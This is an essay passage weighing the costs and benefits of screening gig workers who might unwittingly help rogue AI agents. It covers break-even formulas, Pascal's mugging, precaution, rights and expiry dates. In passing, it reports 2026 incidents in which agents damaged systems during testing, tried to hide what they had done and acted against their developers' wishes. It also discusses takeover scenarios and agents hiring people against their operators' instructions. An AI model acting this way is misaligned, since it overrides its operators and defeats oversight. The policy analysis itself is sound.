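Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare to limit and recover from many kinds of harm, an approach they call resilience, rather than restrict who can use AI. They favour measures that help whichever view of AI turns out to be right, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to be readier to change course if the evidence changes.

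The Hugging Face incident posed a problem for this view because the agents caused damage during the testing that was supposed to catch bad behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident. They also point out that it became public while rogue agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They still recommend defences against specific dangers and name cyberattacks as an urgent one.

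*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, objects to classing some risks as "speculative" and then giving them low priority. That objection seems right, within limits. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike justified a good deal of telescope time, even though the true chance was probably zero. But checks on people can leave some of them without a bank account, a harm that telescope time doesn't cause. If a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to gather more information first, provided there is time to use it. Astronomers had seven years, whereas Christiano is worried about the next six to twelve months.

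### A break-even condition

Neither side can prove its estimate, but it is possible to work out how high the risk would have to be for screening to be worth its cost. Screening pays if

p × r × L + B > C

where

- p is the chance, each year, of a catastrophe that needs human helpers
- r is the share of those catastrophes that screening would prevent
- L is the loss from one of them
- B is the yearly benefit against ordinary crime
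- C is the full yearly cost, including the cost to the people checked.

The figures in this example are assumptions. In a country where 40 million people face a check each year, checks at $5 each cost $200 million. They wrongly exclude 0.5% of those checked, or 200,000 people, who lose $5,000 each, which adds $1 billion. If we value each person's loss of privacy at $20, that adds $800 million. The total cost, C, is then $2 billion.

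Let L be $10 trillion, a little less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and leave out B for now. Screening pays if p × r is more than $2 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 0.0002. That requires p to be above 2% a year if screening would prevent 1% of these catastrophes, or above 0.2% if it would prevent 10%.

| Share prevented (r) | Lowest p that justifies screening | The same, if screening also prevents $1.5 billion of ordinary crime | The same, with no crime benefit and privacy valued at $100 a head |
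|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 52% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.52% |

If B is larger than C, the crime benefit alone justifies the checks. But B should include only crime that platforms' existing checks would have missed, so it is smaller than it first looks.

The dollar value assigned to privacy matters nearly as much, and there is no agreed way to set it. Someone who values the privacy lost to a face scan and a stored passport at $100 per person needs p to be 2.6 times as high as someone who values it at $20.

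Christiano's 10% can't be used directly as p, because p covers only catastrophes that need human helpers. Ignoring smaller catastrophes, if one takeover in 20 needed them, p would be 0.5% and screening would have to prevent at least 4% of those cases. If one in 100 did, p would be 0.1% and screening would have to prevent at least 20%. People who accept his estimate could therefore still disagree about checking gig workers.

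### Why r matters as much as p

Public argument is mostly about the danger of a catastrophe (p). But the case for screening depends on p multiplied by the share of catastrophes that screening prevents (r), so doubling r strengthens the case as much as doubling p.

A rough way to estimate r is to multiply the probabilities of the things that have to go right. Suppose the screen has a 50% chance of catching an errand that the plan depends on, the agent then has a 40% chance of failing to find help elsewhere, and there is a 25% chance that somebody shuts the agent down before it tries again. Then r is 5%, and p has to be above 0.4%. If the errands look ordinary and the screen has only a 10% chance of catching one, r drops to 1%, and p has to be above 2%. A check on workers' identities would probably do worse against unwitting helpers than the screen does in either case.

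p and r are also connected, in a way that weakens the case for screening. The most frightening estimates of p assume AI systems far more capable than people. Those are the systems most likely to write a job description that looks harmless, or to manage without hired help. If r against such a system were 0.01%, p would have to be 200%, which is impossible. Screening is more useful against agents of middling ability, which can plan a crime but make mistakes. The chance of trouble from those agents may be higher, but the loss would usually be much smaller than $10 trillion.

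Test tasks, such as the pieces of a made-up plot, can partly measure r, but no comparable experiment exists for p.

Passing the break-even test is also not enough if another measure does the same job for less. Suppose checks on agents' operators cost $500 million a year and prevent 5% of these catastrophes, so they break even when p is 0.1%. Adding checks on every worker costs another $2 billion and raises the share prevented to 6%. The addition is worth its cost only if p is above 2%, although worker checks assessed on their own, with the same r of 5%, would appear to break even at 0.4%.

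### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The $10 trillion figure for L was fairly arbitrary, and a takeover that killed everybody would be much worse. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which comes to $80 quadrillion for 8 billion people. With that value for L, screening would be worth its cost if it had a one-in-40-million chance each year of preventing such a takeover, and almost any precaution might have that chance.

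Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises his victim an astronomically large reward in return for the victim's wallet. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet seems to have the higher expected value. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong.

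Supporters of screening can reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities, since 10% a year is higher than most people's chance of a car accident. This is a good reason to worry about AI but a weaker reason for screening, because a large p multiplied by a tiny r is still tiny.

Another difficulty is that very small probabilities can support the opposite policy equally well. A national register of everyone who does odd jobs might have a one-in-40-million chance of helping a future dictator, or a misaligned AI that stole it, to gain lasting control. Without evidence, nobody can say which chance is larger. It seems sensible to leave out any benefit that depends on a value of r nobody has come close to demonstrating in a test.

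Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the whole calculation of costs against risk. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that estimating a probability requires either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that we may not know whether a policy raises or lowers the danger.

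The break-even condition avoids part of this problem because nobody has to estimate p in advance. It narrows the disagreement to whether p is above or below, for example, 2%. That helps little if well-informed people put p anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. But a government that refuses to estimate p still has to decide whether to screen, and if it doesn't screen, it is acting as though p × r were small. It would do better to say so and give its reasons.

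### Precaution in both directions

Some people would rather follow the precautionary principle than estimate probabilities. Under the strong form of the principle, nobody should do something that might cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe. Nobody has shown that an AI agent that hires people is safe, so the principle seems to support strict checks.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for more than twenty years that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation can cause serious harm too. It would forbid a check that might leave a refugee without an income or expose a survivor's address to an abusive former partner, but it would also forbid doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives clear guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. A rogue AI is more vivid than a courier who fails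 a selfie check, so the harm to the courier is easier to overlook.

He does accept a narrower principle. A society may reasonably give extra weight to a catastrophic worst outcome when nobody can put a probability on it, as long as it also counts the precaution's downsides. A supporter of screening can build on this by pointing out that exclusion, unlike extinction, is reversible, since a platform can restore an account and pay the person back.

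The harm done by checks is easier to reverse than the harm they are meant to prevent, but this difference is easy to exaggerate. A family that loses its home while an account is frozen may not get it back, and nobody can take back a stolen face scan. The checks themselves could also be difficult to reverse once agencies and companies have built their work around them. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to take modest precautions rather than none, and to prefer ones that are easy to undo.

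### Who pays

Under the assumed figures, half of the $2 billion cost falls on 200,000 people, or one in every 200 of those checked. People like the refugee therefore lose an average of $5,000 each. If p is 1% and r is 5%, screening is worth $5 billion a year, well above its cost, but this is only about 63 cents for each of the world's 8 billion people.

The policy leaves the losers worse off unless somebody actually compensates them. An economist might say that it still passes because the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and have some left over. The losers are also likely to be poorer than average, so each lost dollar hurts them more. British Treasury guidance has used a formula that counts a pound about two and a half times as heavily for somebody on half the median income. Applying that weight to the lost income raises C from $2 billion to $3.5 billion, so p has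 to be 75% higher.

There are two decent replies. One is that poor people would also suffer in a catastrophe, often first and worst, and are frequent victims of the ordinary fraud that screening would reduce. The other is that the unfairness is avoidable. A levy on companies that build or run AI agents could pay for human reviewers and compensate workers whom a platform wrongly shut out. This is easier to justify than making couriers bear the losses, because the companies create the danger and make money from agents.

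But compensation would be hard to administer. People who fail a check at sign-up have no past earnings to show what they lost, and many people who lose accounts never learn why. The $1 billion would also have to be paid in cash, whereas most of the $5 billion benefit comes from avoiding a harm that probably would not have happened that year. Supporters would find it harder to win approval for screening, even where its estimated benefits exceed its costs, if they had to raise the compensation first.

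### Whether rights can go into the sum

All these calculations treat privacy and access as amounts that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Many people think that is a mistake. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", limits on what we may do to a person however much it would benefit others. On this view, valuing the harm of a forced face scan at $20 rather than $100 doesn't make the scan more acceptable.

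Narayanan and Kapoor make a political version of the objection, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say it is unclear how to measure the harm of breaking that principle.

The usual reply is that few rights are absolute. European courts let governments limit privacy for a serious purpose if they limit it no more than necessary. Many philosophers who believe in rights think that preventing a sufficiently terrible disaster could justify overriding them, and the people such a disaster would kill have rights too.

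This reply is stronger when the danger is established than when it is still disputed. Since July 2026, it has been hard to reasonably deny that agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but it is still easy to reasonably deny that they will cause a catastrophe through people they hire to run errands. The objection therefore has more force against compulsory checks on workers than against duties on the people who run agents, because those who run agents have chosen to do something that may endanger others.

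A government could also consider rights first and rule out designs that nobody should have to put up with, such as freezing wages for finished work with no explanation or appeal. It could then compare the costs and benefits of the remaining designs. This would not satisfy a strict follower of Nozick, but it would prevent a large guess about L from justifying the excluded designs.

### Waiting for better evidence

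So far, the choice has been between screening now and never. Governments could also wait, or build a system and leave it off.

The following example draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a speculative risk. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that we live in a dangerous world, where p is 10% a year, and a nine-in-ten chance that p is zero, so p averages 1%. If r is 1%, screening everyone this year would cost $2 billion for an expected benefit of $1 billion, so it isn't worth doing.

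Now suppose a standby system costs $100 million, and we learn from evidence which world we are in before anything terrible happens. In the dangerous world, the government switches the system on and gains $10 billion at a cost of $2 billion, a net gain of $8 billion. The chance of being in that world is one in ten, so the standby system is worth $800 million on average, eight times its cost.

The evidence might come too late, but the standby breaks even if the evidence arrives in time in one of every eight scenarios where the threat is real. If it arrives in time less often than that, the standby costs more than it is worth.

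Whether to wait therefore depends a good deal on whether there will be a warning. Kapoor and Narayanan think the 2026 incidents show that there will be, because the agents' behaviour came to light while the harm was small. Christiano fears that AI companies' ways of assessing risk are too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. OpenAI's week of not knowing supports him on that point, since nobody acted on the warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on losing control of AI recommends systematic monitoring now, because a government that waits for a dramatic moment is likely to rush.

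Monitoring would need to look for agents hiring people against their operators' instructions. A confirmed case would be strong evidence of the threat, as would a test in which current agents did this repeatedly without a hint. A rise in the number of jobs posted by agents would not be strong evidence, because operators presumably asked for most of those jobs.

Once a standby system exists, a government can also switch it on for some other reason. The $100 million figure doesn't include this risk, which is why Bostrom was uneasy about his own version. Agreeing on forms, legal powers and appeal procedures in advance carries much less of this risk than collecting everybody's documents in advance, and it may take up most of the preparation time anyway.

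### Expiry dates

Lawmakers who do switch on a check can give it an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to keep it. Congress did this with Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it easier for investigators to obtain business records. It passed the Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005.

Congress kept renewing Section 215, which was meant to last four years. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not what people said. Most of the public knew nothing about this until Edward Snowden disclosed it in 2013. The following January, an independent federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the bulk programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism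 investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let Section 215 lapse in March 2020, after more than eighteen years.

Without the expiry date, Congress might not have had to return to the subject in 2015, and the power might still exist. But lawmakers voted on renewal for years while the public did not know how the government was using the law, and officials did not have to show that it worked.

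An expiry date on checks for AI proxies would be more useful if renewal depended on published results. Platforms could report how many made-up plots their screens caught, how many workers they wrongly shut out and how long those workers waited for their money. The law could also require platforms to delete the documents and face scans when the checks end, because most of the harm to privacy would remain if platforms kept the data.
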